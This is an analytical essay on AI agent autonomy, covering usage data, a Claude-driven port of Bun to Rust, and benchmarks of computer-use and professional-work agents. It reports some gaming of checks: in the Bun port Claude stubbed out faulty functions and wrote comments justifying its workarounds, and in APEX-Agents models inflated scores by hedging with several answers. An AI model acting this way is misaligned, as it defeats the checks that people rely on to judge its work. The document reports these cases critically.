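1. Claude can complete long tasks without help. METR estimated that Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours.
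2. In actual use it works alone for much less time than that. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasts longer than about 42 minutes.
3. The longest turns grew smoothly, without a jump when each new model came out, so the models' ability can't have been the only thing limiting them.
4. Therefore models are capable of more autonomy than they exercise.

Comparing five hours with 42 minutes is the weakest step, because a time horizon measures how long a task would take a human, not how long the model runs. Anthropic warns against comparing the two directly. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Opus 4.7 ran for 14 hours and built a software package that would have taken human engineers between two and 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is between 6 and 49 hours of human work for each hour of running.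 A 42-minute turn would then do between 4 and 34 hours of human work, so the longest turns may have done about as much work as METR's five-hour estimate, or more. One project with a later model is a poor basis for a conversion rate, but it shows that the comparison can't establish a gap.

Much of the gap at the median may exist because people ask for many small things, not because they distrust agents. A programmer who wants a variable renamed has no five-hour task to delegate at that moment, so the 45 seconds this takes are not a sign of unused autonomy.

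The length of task a model can "handle" also depends on the success rate required. At an 80% success rate, METR's horizon for Opus 4.5 was only 27 minutes. Performance in actual use was no better. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that in November 2025 Claude succeeded on roughly 60% of API requests for tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and about 45% of those for tasks of over five hours. When those figures came out, Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory said that Claude tends to struggle most on the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human direction more valuable there. If so, the work succeeds because of at least some of the supervision that the overhang argument treats as unused capacity.

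The longest turns grew smoothly, which is evidence against each new model immediately making them longer. But the growth would look gradual even if better models ultimately caused all of it, because Anthropic plots a seven-day average over a fast-growing population, and people take weeks to learn what a new model can do.

Anthropic also reports data from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Getting better results with fewer interventions is a good sign for delegation, but it doesn't clearly show an overhang, meaning a gap between what the models could handle and what people allowed them to do. Anthropic released better models during those months, including Opus 4.5, so staff may have given the models more latitude about as fast as the models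 improved. The gap might have stayed the same or even closed.

The evidence also varies in quality. Turn lengths, approvals and interruptions come from the product's own records. Claude rated success, complexity, autonomy and human involvement by reading transcripts of Claude's work, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its staff from checking most of these ratings by hand. A model that misses a mistake while working may well miss it again when rating the result, which would make its tasks look more successful than they were. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting the code that runs it, which avoids relying on such ratings. This would show what a developer allows the agent to do, but not how people use it.

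Sampling calls instead of deployments also makes human involvement harder to measure. In the earlier example of a company with 90 pipelines and 10 coding agents, the agents make about 92% of the calls. If people check only the pipelines, they are involved in 90% of deployments but only 8% of calls. If they watch only the agents, the figures are 10% and 92%. So even with the 73% in Anthropic's sample, it is quite uncertain how many organisations supervise their agents.

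Anthropic also has a financial interest in this argument, since longer runs use more tokens and customers pay for tokens. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that the company has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary to users and investors. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI have promoted a similar story about unused ability. The February study also advises governments against requiring approval for every action, a rule that would make Anthropic's product slower and less attractive. These interests don't make the figures wrong, and Anthropic published several that give its argument little support, including the 45-second median. But they are a reason to give the measurements more weight than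 the name "overhang".

The name also suggests that the gap is temporary and ought to close. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan reject the underlying assumption that the technology has an inner logic leading towards full automation. They think developers could equally well build AI for collaboration, which poses its own technical problems. On that view, a company that keeps people making decisions may already have the arrangement it wants. Companies also have ordinary reasons to restrict agents, such as liability and the cost of mistakes, and these don't disappear when a model improves.

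The blog posts in the June index are better evidence for some kind of overhang. For similar requests, people gave Claude far more latitude in one product than in the other, and a gap remained when the class of model was the same. So the model can't be the only thing limiting latitude in chat. But the index doesn't report whether the posts written from a single prompt were as good as those that took 13 rounds, and the argument depends on that. A proper test would give the same tasks to the same model, choose at random which runs people supervise closely, and have judges compare the results without knowing which runs those were. Any difference in quality would measure how much close supervision improves the work. If the results were equally good, people would be holding agents back for little benefit.

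## Coding agents used for work other than coding

Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample, and The Decoder described other industries as "barely getting started". This may be because agents are specialists suited to the characteristics of software, or because programmers were the first to use a tool that works in almost any field.

### Two explanations

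The argument for specialization goes like this:

1. Agents work well with little supervision when a program can check the results, people can cheaply undo mistakes, and the model has trained on many examples.
2. Code has all three features.
3. Most other work lacks at least one of them.
4. Therefore agents will stay concentrated in software.

Code has these features. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) attributes the early use of language models in software partly to code's structure and the large amount of it available for training. Programmers also save their work in commits, which are recorded changes that they can reverse later. By contrast, no program can check whether a lawyer's letter to the other side in a dispute was wise, and the lawyer can't take the letter back after sending it.

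But the conclusion assumes that other work won't change, and people can add some of these features to it. For example, an accountant can write down the rules that the month-end accounts must satisfy, and a program can then check the accounts against them.

The argument for generality starts from what code can do:

1. Most of what office workers handle exists on a computer as files, databases or messages.
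2. A program can read, change or create any of these.
3. A coding agent can write and run such programs.
4. Therefore a coding agent can do most office work.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because being able to change something doesn't ensure that the change is the right one. A short script can replace a clause in every contract in a folder, and it will run equally well whether the new clause is sensible or ruinous. The argument does show that an agent needs no special tool for each profession, which removes one obstacle to generality. Only evidence can show whether the agent does good work in those professions. If the generality argument is right, use of coding agents outside software should keep growing, and those users should succeed nearly as often as programmers do.

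### Claude Code outside software jobs

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and classified the session as one of nine kinds of work. The mix of work changed considerably from October to April.

| Kind of work | Whole period | October 2025 | April 2026 |
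|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 26% | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software | 17% | 14% | 21% |
| Analysing data and writing documents | 13% | About 10% | About 20% |

The last row supports the generality argument, since these sessions used code only as a means to something else, if at all. But about four-fifths of sessions in April still involved building, running or understanding software. The study also excludes sessions with no human participant, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity.

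Anthropic had Claude infer each user's occupation from clues such as file names and vocabulary, which it could do in about 70% of sessions. A lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts still counts as a lawyer. Outside software, the fastest-growing groups were managers, salespeople and lawyers. Companies increasingly used coding agents to give non-technical staff their own software, according to later interviews with 58 Anthropic customers described in HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* (2026).

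People outside software occupations succeed almost as often as programmers when they use coding agents to produce code. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success if Claude judges that the user achieved their aim and the transcript contains at least one concrete sign of it, such as passing tests, a commit or the user's confirmation. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. They were at least partly successful in 89% of these sessions, compared with 88% for everyone else.

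Subject knowledge matters more than programming skill. Claude rated users on their expertise in the task, so an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a Python script must enforce counts as an expert. Users rated as novices had a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure without any code written, compared with 5–7% for the others.

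So the user often supplies the knowledge of what change is needed, which the generality argument leaves out. Anthropic also had Claude list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Experts also got more work from each instruction. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Anthropic suggests that a decline in the importance of expertise would be a sign that models were supplying the judgement themselves. Such a decline would be much better evidence of general agents than growth in the number of lawyers using Claude Code.

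The success rates are biased because they treat commits and passing tests as evidence of success, and these are signs that software works. A session could count as a verified success even if the lawyer's script runs smoothly but flags the wrong clauses. The measure is therefore least reliable for this kind of work, where the generality argument most needs support. Claude also rated expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user who writes clearly may score higher on both. Lawyers who choose to work with a coding agent are also probably not typical of their profession.

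### What scientists do with it

Scientists are a useful test because they produce knowledge, even when they write programs to get it. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions, which took place on consumer plans in August and September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). The figures below come from the EconoTimes article and compare use of Claude with Anthropic's estimates of how researchers spend their time.

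| Research activity | Share of researchers' time | Share of chat and Cowork sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Developing ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Nearly half of the Claude Code sessions used code to answer a research question, which fits the generality argument. But data analysis is also the part of research most like programming, because the material is already on a computer and a script that fails usually produces an error message. Gathering data takes slightly more of researchers' time than analysis does but makes up only about an eighth of the sessions, partly because it often requires physical work. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) reports almost no use for the fifth of tasks rated lowest for what AI could do, which includes most physical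 tasks.

In a survey of 528 scientists, mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences, respondents ranked developing ideas as the most important activity for their results, but it is the least common activity in the table. Anthropic may have classified some sessions that included this work as something else, and some scientists may prefer to develop ideas themselves. Still, the agent did the most work where the next step was easiest to specify.

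Use is also concentrated in particular fields. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of the Claude Code research sessions. That is about 11 times as many sessions per person as for other researchers. The other two-thirds of sessions come from outside computer science, though many of those researchers already wrote code for a living. In Anthropic's early 2026 survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, economists had the highest adoption of coding agents, at 39%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more than twice as often*.

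A count based on public records is much lower. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, a summary of a study by Yang, reports on 15,933 scientists with active accounts on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. By February 2026, 331 of them (2.1%) had made commits with Claude Code. The count misses private work and other companies' agents, but it covers only scientists who already program, so adoption among all scientists was probably not much higher then.

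### The port of Bun

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand. Mistakes in this caused many of Bun's crashes. The language Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes.

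*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model, so he was describing his employer's product. Part of his account has outside support from Willison (2026), who found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released Claude Code program, which runs on Bun.

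Sumner ran about 50 workflows, each a loop that worked through a list of jobs such as files to translate or errors to fix. Typically, one copy of Claude did a job, two others looked for faults in the result, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the changes but not the first copy's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, about 64 copies ran at once.

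Before the translation began, Sumner spent three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should map onto Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. When he started the rest, the copies of Claude began interfering with one another within about two minutes, because some used commands that set aside or discarded others' unfinished changes. Sumner had Claude ban those commands in the workflow.

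None of the translated program worked at first. After the agents had rearranged its parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Claude began removing them by replacing faulty functions with empty placeholders, and wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies of Claude to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and within a few hours Claude had stopped doing both.

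The agents then worked through Bun's existing tests, which contain over a million checks. In two days the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new version once every test passed on every supported system and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

| Matter | Sumner's decisions | The agents' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Move to Rust, all at once, and keep the old design | None |
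| Translation rules | Discussed the guide with Claude and read it through | Wrote the guide and proposed how long each piece of data should stay in memory |
| Process | Set the roles, the trial run and the bans | Wrote and edited the workflows at his request |
| Code | Read much of it beside the original, and changed the process when it went wrong | Wrote the Rust in each file and chose how to fix each error |
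| Completion | Required every test to pass and chose when to merge | Chose how to answer each reviewer's objections |

The division of labour was the same as in the Claude Code study, but on a far larger scale. The agents made an enormous number of decisions about how to carry out the port, while Sumner chose the aim and decided what counted as finished. He also made several corrections that the agents had missed.

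Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or 6,000 hours at 2,000 hours each. The agents worked for at most about 16,900 hours in total, since no more than 64 ran at once over the 11 days. A single agent might have needed as long as 704 days. Most of the speed came from running agents in parallel, which was possible because the job could be split into files, errors and tests. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner adds that his team would never have spent a year on a rewrite, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time.

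The port had the features in the specialization argument to an unusual degree. The old program defined correct behaviour, its tests were in a third language and so worked on both versions, and Sumner didn't have to release anything until he was satisfied. It was also a translation, Drexler's favourite example of a service, and it had a definite end. Anthropic reports that its developers ported ten other code packages in a month, each tens to hundreds of thousands of lines long, so Bun was not an exception. But those were the same kind of job, so they are weak evidence of how agents would handle a year-long lawsuit.

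A million checks missed 19 known faults that the new version introduced, all since fixed. In one case, the Zig code performed a necessary step inside a check. Rust leaves that type of check out of the version that users receive, so the step disappeared from that version, while the version for developers kept working. The first Rust version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count.

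### More code, fewer extra products

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found that AI tools increased coding activity much more than finished software. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, raised the number of commits by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions for others to use) by 30%.

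Their explanation is that people still do the later steps, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. Elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, production needs the two in fixed proportions, and a high value means that they are nearly interchangeable. For one stage of production, with both inputs given equal weight for illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

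*Y* = (½*A*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3)

where *Y* is finished output, *A* is the code from AI, and *H* is human effort on the next step. All three start at 1. If *A* rises by 180% while *H* stays the same, *Y* rises by 24%. If *A* becomes infinite, *Y* still rises by only 26%. Nearly all of the possible gain has then already happened, and any more must come from the human step.

A release can contain more than it used to, so a count of releases may understate the gain. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps rose, but their total use in the first three months after launch didn't increase in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and we can't tell which from the data. The study also doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, such as the lawyer's script.

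Companies can also automate the human step. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output within a year, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review, and merging adds it to the shared code.

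By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted AI, and with coworkers in the same month, and attribute a 1.46-fold increase to the tools. They treat the exact size of that increase as uncertain because developers chose when to adopt. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so people weren't reaching the target by splitting up their work. But He and colleagues stress that their checks don't show the value of the added code.

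Reviewers couldn't keep up as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Over the same period, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company automated much of the human check once it had become the bottleneck, roughly as Gwern predicted. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is mildly reassuring, but this measure would miss code that works but is hard to maintain.

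The gains also varied within the company. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern programming languages, so age may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, agents help with some software work more than others, so a forecast for law or accounting based on the best cases in programming would probably be too optimistic.

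## Computer-use agents and paid work outside software

Researchers have also tested agents directly on paid work outside software. Some of this work happens in programs that an agent can't easily control with code, such as an old expenses portal. A computer-use agent operates these programs through the screen, as a person does.

### From screenshot to click

Suppose an employee asks an agent to file an expense claim. The harness sends the model the request and a screenshot of the portal. The model returns an action, such as a click 640 pixels from the left edge and 210 from the top, where the screenshot shows a "New claim" button. The harness makes the click, waits a few seconds and sends a new screenshot. If the claim form has opened, the model moves on to the first field. If the screen looks the same, the click may have missed or the page may still be loading, and the model has to determine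 which.

In a browser, the harness can send the model a text version of the page instead of a screenshot. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains that the harness attaches an identifier to each element, such as a button or a text box, and the model names the one to click. This avoids a problem with screenshots, where the model can pick the right button but click slightly to one side of it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) mentions this problem in connection with smartphone agents.

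Developers usually connect an agent to a program through an API, which somebody has to build and maintain, and many older programs don't have one. But nearly every office program has a screen interface designed for people. An agent that could use any such interface reliably wouldn't need a separate connection to each program. This would largely remove one possible piece of evidence against general agents, that each new field needs its own tools. OpenAI's product page *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the ability to work across websites, desktop applications and internal tools without APIs.

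### Long workflows on a desktop

OSWorld, an early test of computer use, consists of tasks that take a person about two minutes each. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a checked version of it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, argues that this score overstates what agents can do and introduces 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours.

One task is to file an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's policy, match receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. While it is working, a new email arrives that changes the task. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent should ask about it before submitting the claim. A second model plays the user and answers from a limited set of facts. At the end, the test compares the state of the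 computer with a list of checkpoints, which average about 27 per task.

In June 2026 the best agent, running on Opus 4.8, passed every checkpoint in 20.6% of the tasks. None of the models compared completed any of the longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes. Agents mostly handled individual clicks well, but they failed because they lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed instead of asking the user, or didn't check their work.

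They also spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes, which is a problem on long tasks. If a single uncorrected mistake spoils a task, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete only about 5% of 300-step tasks, while one that gets 99.9% right will complete about 74%.

The price was high too. Each attempt with the best agent cost about $72, so each completed task cost about $350.

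The workflows may not represent professional work well. Roughly 90% came from trained annotators who had learned the field from tutorials, manuals and their own experiments with the software. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but were too expensive to use for more than a few of them.

Many of these agents also avoided the graphical interface when they could. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those and the graphical interface. A "computer-use agent" is therefore often a coding agent that can also see the screen, so its score doesn't separately measure how well it uses a graphical interface.

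### Nine out of ten checkpoints

The Opus 4.8 run that completed 20.6% of the tasks scored 54.8% under partial scoring, which gives credit for each checkpoint passed. The gap can be much larger, since an agent that passed nine of ten checkpoints in every task would score 90% under partial scoring and 0% under full scoring.

The gap between the average score and the completion rate depends on how failures are spread across tasks. If an agent passes each of *n* checkpoints with probability *q*, independently of the others, it completes *q*^*n* of its tasks. With *q* at 90%, it completes 35% of tasks with ten checkpoints but only 6% of tasks with 27. If Opus 4.8's failures had been independent, its average of 54.8% would have meant almost no completed tasks. Its failures were much more concentrated: it completed 20.6% of the workflows perfectly and averaged about 43% on the rest ((54.8 − 20.6)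 / 79.4 ≈ 0.43).

In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra, and 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These are partial scores, so they belong beside the 54.8% from June and not the 20.6%. The share of tasks that Astra completed could be anywhere from zero to 72.6%. If *x* is the average score on the tasks it didn't complete, the share it did complete is

*f* = (0.726 − *x*) / (1 − *x*)

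Astra completed about 52% of the tasks if *x* was 43%, as for Opus 4.8, and about 32% if *x* was 60%. Either figure would be a large improvement in three months, but we can't tell from the published score which is closer to the truth. OpenAI estimated that Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

Full completion is the relevant measure for replacing a workflow, because nobody is there to finish what the agent leaves undone. An expense claim with the wrong amount is wrong even if every other field is correct. Partial scores are more useful for judging how well an agent assists a person, provided that the person can find what is missing. Suppose an agent leaves 45% of a 96-minute workflow undone, and finishing that part takes a proportional 43 minutes. The person saves about half an hour if checking the agent's work takes 20 minutes, but would have been quicker without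 the agent if checking takes an hour.

An agent can pass every checkpoint in a task and still cause a problem that the checkpoints don't cover. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent could upload a software project while exposing a secret key stored in one of the project's files.

### Work that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a paying client would accept an agent's work. It contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients, in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the original brief and files, and three people compare its result with the professional's. The agent succeeds only if they judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The index excludes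 projects that require talking to the client or working in a team.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Some failures were crude, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026) put the figure at 16.1% in *Import AI 464*.

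Better testing conditions explain part of this rise. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the software they needed. Agents tested in July had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized each result as a demanding client would. But the models clearly mattered too. Under the July conditions, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3% of projects and Opus 4.8 on 8.3%, about half of Fable 5's rate, although Fable 5 had three times their budget.

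The agents did no worse on projects that took people longer, contrary to the assumption behind METR's time horizons. The models still can't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they need only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours.

Automated judging also failed. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. For one architectural project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice the mismatch, and using 3D software is one of the things agents do worst.

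### Reports, contracts and valuations

Agents do much better when the result is mainly text or an ordinary office file. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), uses tasks for 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer, or call it a tie. In October 2025 the best models were approaching the professionals in quality. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74% of its comparisons.

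The 74% measures experts' preferences rather than task completion, and an expert can prefer one report to another without thinking that either is ready to send. The tasks also come with all the necessary information or a clear way to find it, so they leave out much of the work of an ordinary office day. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since run newer models on GDPval tasks and found that Astra needs 24 turns per task, while Fable 5.1 needs 60. But its scores compare models with one another, not with professionals, so they don't update the 74%.

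*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. To build it, teams of professionals acted out client projects for five to ten days, producing an average of 166 files per project. The agent has to find what it needs in those files to complete tasks such as valuing a company or reviewing a contract. It uses tools for email, documents and spreadsheets, not a screen. Professionals estimated that the tasks take just under two hours on average.

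In January 2026 the best agent met every criterion in 24.0% of tasks, and met 39.5% of the criteria on average. The gap between full and partial scores is smaller than in OSWorld 2.0, perhaps partly because each task has only about four criteria.

That summer Mercor, the company behind the test, discovered that some models were improving their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. The grader checked only whether the right answer was present, so an agent that offered three valuations of a company could pass if one was correct, even though a client would not know which to use. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version with 240 clearer tasks and a grader that rejects such answers. In September Fable 5.1 led the revised test with 68.6%, and by late October Mercor's *APEX newsletter* showed Gemini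 4 Argon at 82.4%.

The rise from 24% to 82.4% overstates the models' progress, because the revision also raised scores by making tasks clearer. But scores were already rising before the revision. Opus 4.6 reached 30% in February, and Mercor later reported 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, though hedged answers may have inflated some of the older results.

Reliability is lower than these scores suggest. Astra, the most consistent model in September, passed 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts and failed each of the others at least once.

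| Test | Typical human time | What the score means | Score at launch | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, full | 1.6 hours (median) | Tasks with every checkpoint passed | 20.6% (June 2026) | – |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial | 1.6 hours (median) | Average credit per task | 54.8% (June 2026) | 72.6% (September 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 11.5 hours (median) | Projects a client would accept | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
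| GDPval | 7 hours (average) | Comparisons won or tied | Approaching experts (October 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | About 2 hours (average) | Tasks with every criterion met | 24.0% (January 2026) | 82.4% (October 2026, revised test) |

The most striking gap is between 15.8% on freelance projects and 82.4% on professional services. Newer models explain some of it, but Fable 5.1, a close relative of the model that led on freelance projects, scored 68.6% on the professional tasks. Length can't explain the rest if longer freelance projects were no harder for the models. The kind of output probably matters more. In the original APEX-Agents, 88% of the tasks required a written reply, while freelance projects often require a drawing, model or video that the agent has to make and inspect in graphical software.

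This counts against describing these systems as general agents, since a general agent should do well in both. It also suggests that computer use is a bottleneck, at least for work that a person has to see or hear to judge.

If agents score highly on these tests, Brand and Burnham expect people to delegate more tasks and spend more of their time planning and checking, as programmers already do. High scores wouldn't show that agents could take over whole professions, because the tests give the agent a defined task, whereas professionals often have to discover what the client wants through repeated conversations.

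### Who uses browser agents

The most widely available computer-use agents work in a web browser. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Meta, but left out Google's Project Mariner, then in beta, because it couldn't complete the tasks.

There is little evidence about what people do with computer-use agents. Perplexity published a study of its browser agent, Comet, in December 2025. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examines 177,000 tools built for agents, reports that Perplexity found use mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations. This suggests that people use the agent outside programming, but it can't show how much of anyone's job the agent does, because a lawyer who has it book a hotel for a vacation also works in a knowledge-intensive occupation.

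*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), an OpenAI study published in June, covers Codex, which began as a coding agent. The study describes individual customers' use as varied and often poorly integrated with their regular work. OpenAI was more confident about computer use when it launched Astra in September. Fortune (2026) quotes Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, as saying that computer use was now "bringing real value to people every day", and describes the company's demonstration video as seamless but staged.

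Some browser agents have a lot of freedom within a task. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* places Comet at the highest levels of autonomy in its catalogue because it needs no further approval once a user starts it, while ChatGPT's agent asks for approval before sensitive actions.

Website owners can still object to computer-use agents. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. An agent that can use a website without a technical integration may still need the website owner's permission, which limits how general such agents can be, however well the model uses a screen.

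### Did agents join the workforce?

At the start of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. His colleague Kevin Weil gave filling out paperwork and booking hotels as examples. A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that none of this had happened.

In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport accepts that coding agents had become impressive, but argues that agents hadn't spread to other work as expected and that no other field had an equivalent of Claude Code. He describes ChatGPT's agent spending 14 minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. He concludes that nobody yet knows how to build the promised digital employees.

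The test results support his view of 2025. In October 2025, the best agent could complete one in 40 freelance projects to a client's satisfaction, and in January 2026, the best agent failed three-quarters of the professional tasks in APEX-Agents. GDPval's results were more favourable to agents, but it tested them on well-defined assignments.

Newport's argument is weaker as a guide to 2026. By June, trouble with basic screen control was no longer the main cause of failure in OSWorld 2.0, so his example of the drop-down menu was dated. Anthropic's Cowork had brought the methods of Claude Code to office work in January, the same month Newport was looking back on 2025. He also quotes Gary Marcus as saying that language models could never deliver what the companies had promised. Agents built on language models have since made large gains on professional tasks, which makes that prediction hard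 to defend for well-defined assignments.

A digital employee would also have to learn how its company does things, which new employees often do by reading old messages or asking a colleague. The revised APEX-Agents tests a small part of this by placing some of the conventions an agent needs in emails and other files. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the messages in only about 15% of its runs, despite being told in its instructions that they could contain useful information. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched them in 93%. Ritchie and colleagues found a related weakness in late 2025, when GPT-5 had to identify customer requests that were really returns. It missed one from a parent who wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived.

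Newport's conclusion therefore holds up better for whole jobs than for tasks. The best agents can now complete many two-hour assignments in finance, consulting and law, but they still can't complete most commissioned freelance projects. Test scores can't show whether that is enough to bring about the change Altman predicted in what companies produce.

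## AI inside company workflows

Companies that build AI into their processes mostly fix the order of the steps in advance and have a person check the result. This practice is the best evidence that frontier AI is deployed as task automation, because it is found in many industries and shows how much freedom companies give the AI. Anthropic found that a large share of business traffic on its API was automated, but this is weaker evidence because it doesn't show whether the company or the AI chose the steps.

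### What the builders of agents reported

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 306 practitioners who build AI agents and interviews with 20 teams, conducted between April and November 2025. The main survey results cover the 86 responses that described a system in regular use or in a pilot. The study is more independent of the companies selling models than most evidence on deployment, though Amazon, Google and IBM were among its donors.

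The survey questions were optional, so the number of answers behind each figure varies a lot.

| Finding | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developers fixed the sequence of tasks in advance | 80% | 16 of 20 case studies |
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| The agent takes fewer than five steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 survey answers |
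| The team uses an off-the-shelf model without training it further | 70% | 14 of 20 case studies |
| People check whether the output is correct | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| The main users are people, not other software | 93% | 67 survey answers |

The systems covered 26 fields, and one system could belong to several. The most common fields were technology (48%), finance and banking (44%) and corporate services (42%). These systems look much less concentrated in software than Anthropic's sample of tool calls, partly because a coding agent that makes many calls counts here as only one system.

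Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without a planned sequence of steps. That agent moved company code to newer versions of Spark, a data-processing program. It worked in an isolated copy of the company's systems, and the team merged its changes only after automatic checks, the same protections used in the port of Bun.

Fixing the order of an agent's steps is different from limiting how many it takes. Some of the fixed pipelines had more than 20 subtasks, while an agent that stops after ten steps may have chosen each one itself. A run can also end after four steps because the job is finished, so the 68% includes some agents with small jobs as well as those deliberately restricted. The interviewed teams said they set limits because problems were complex, the agent's plans were unpredictable, or users couldn't wait.

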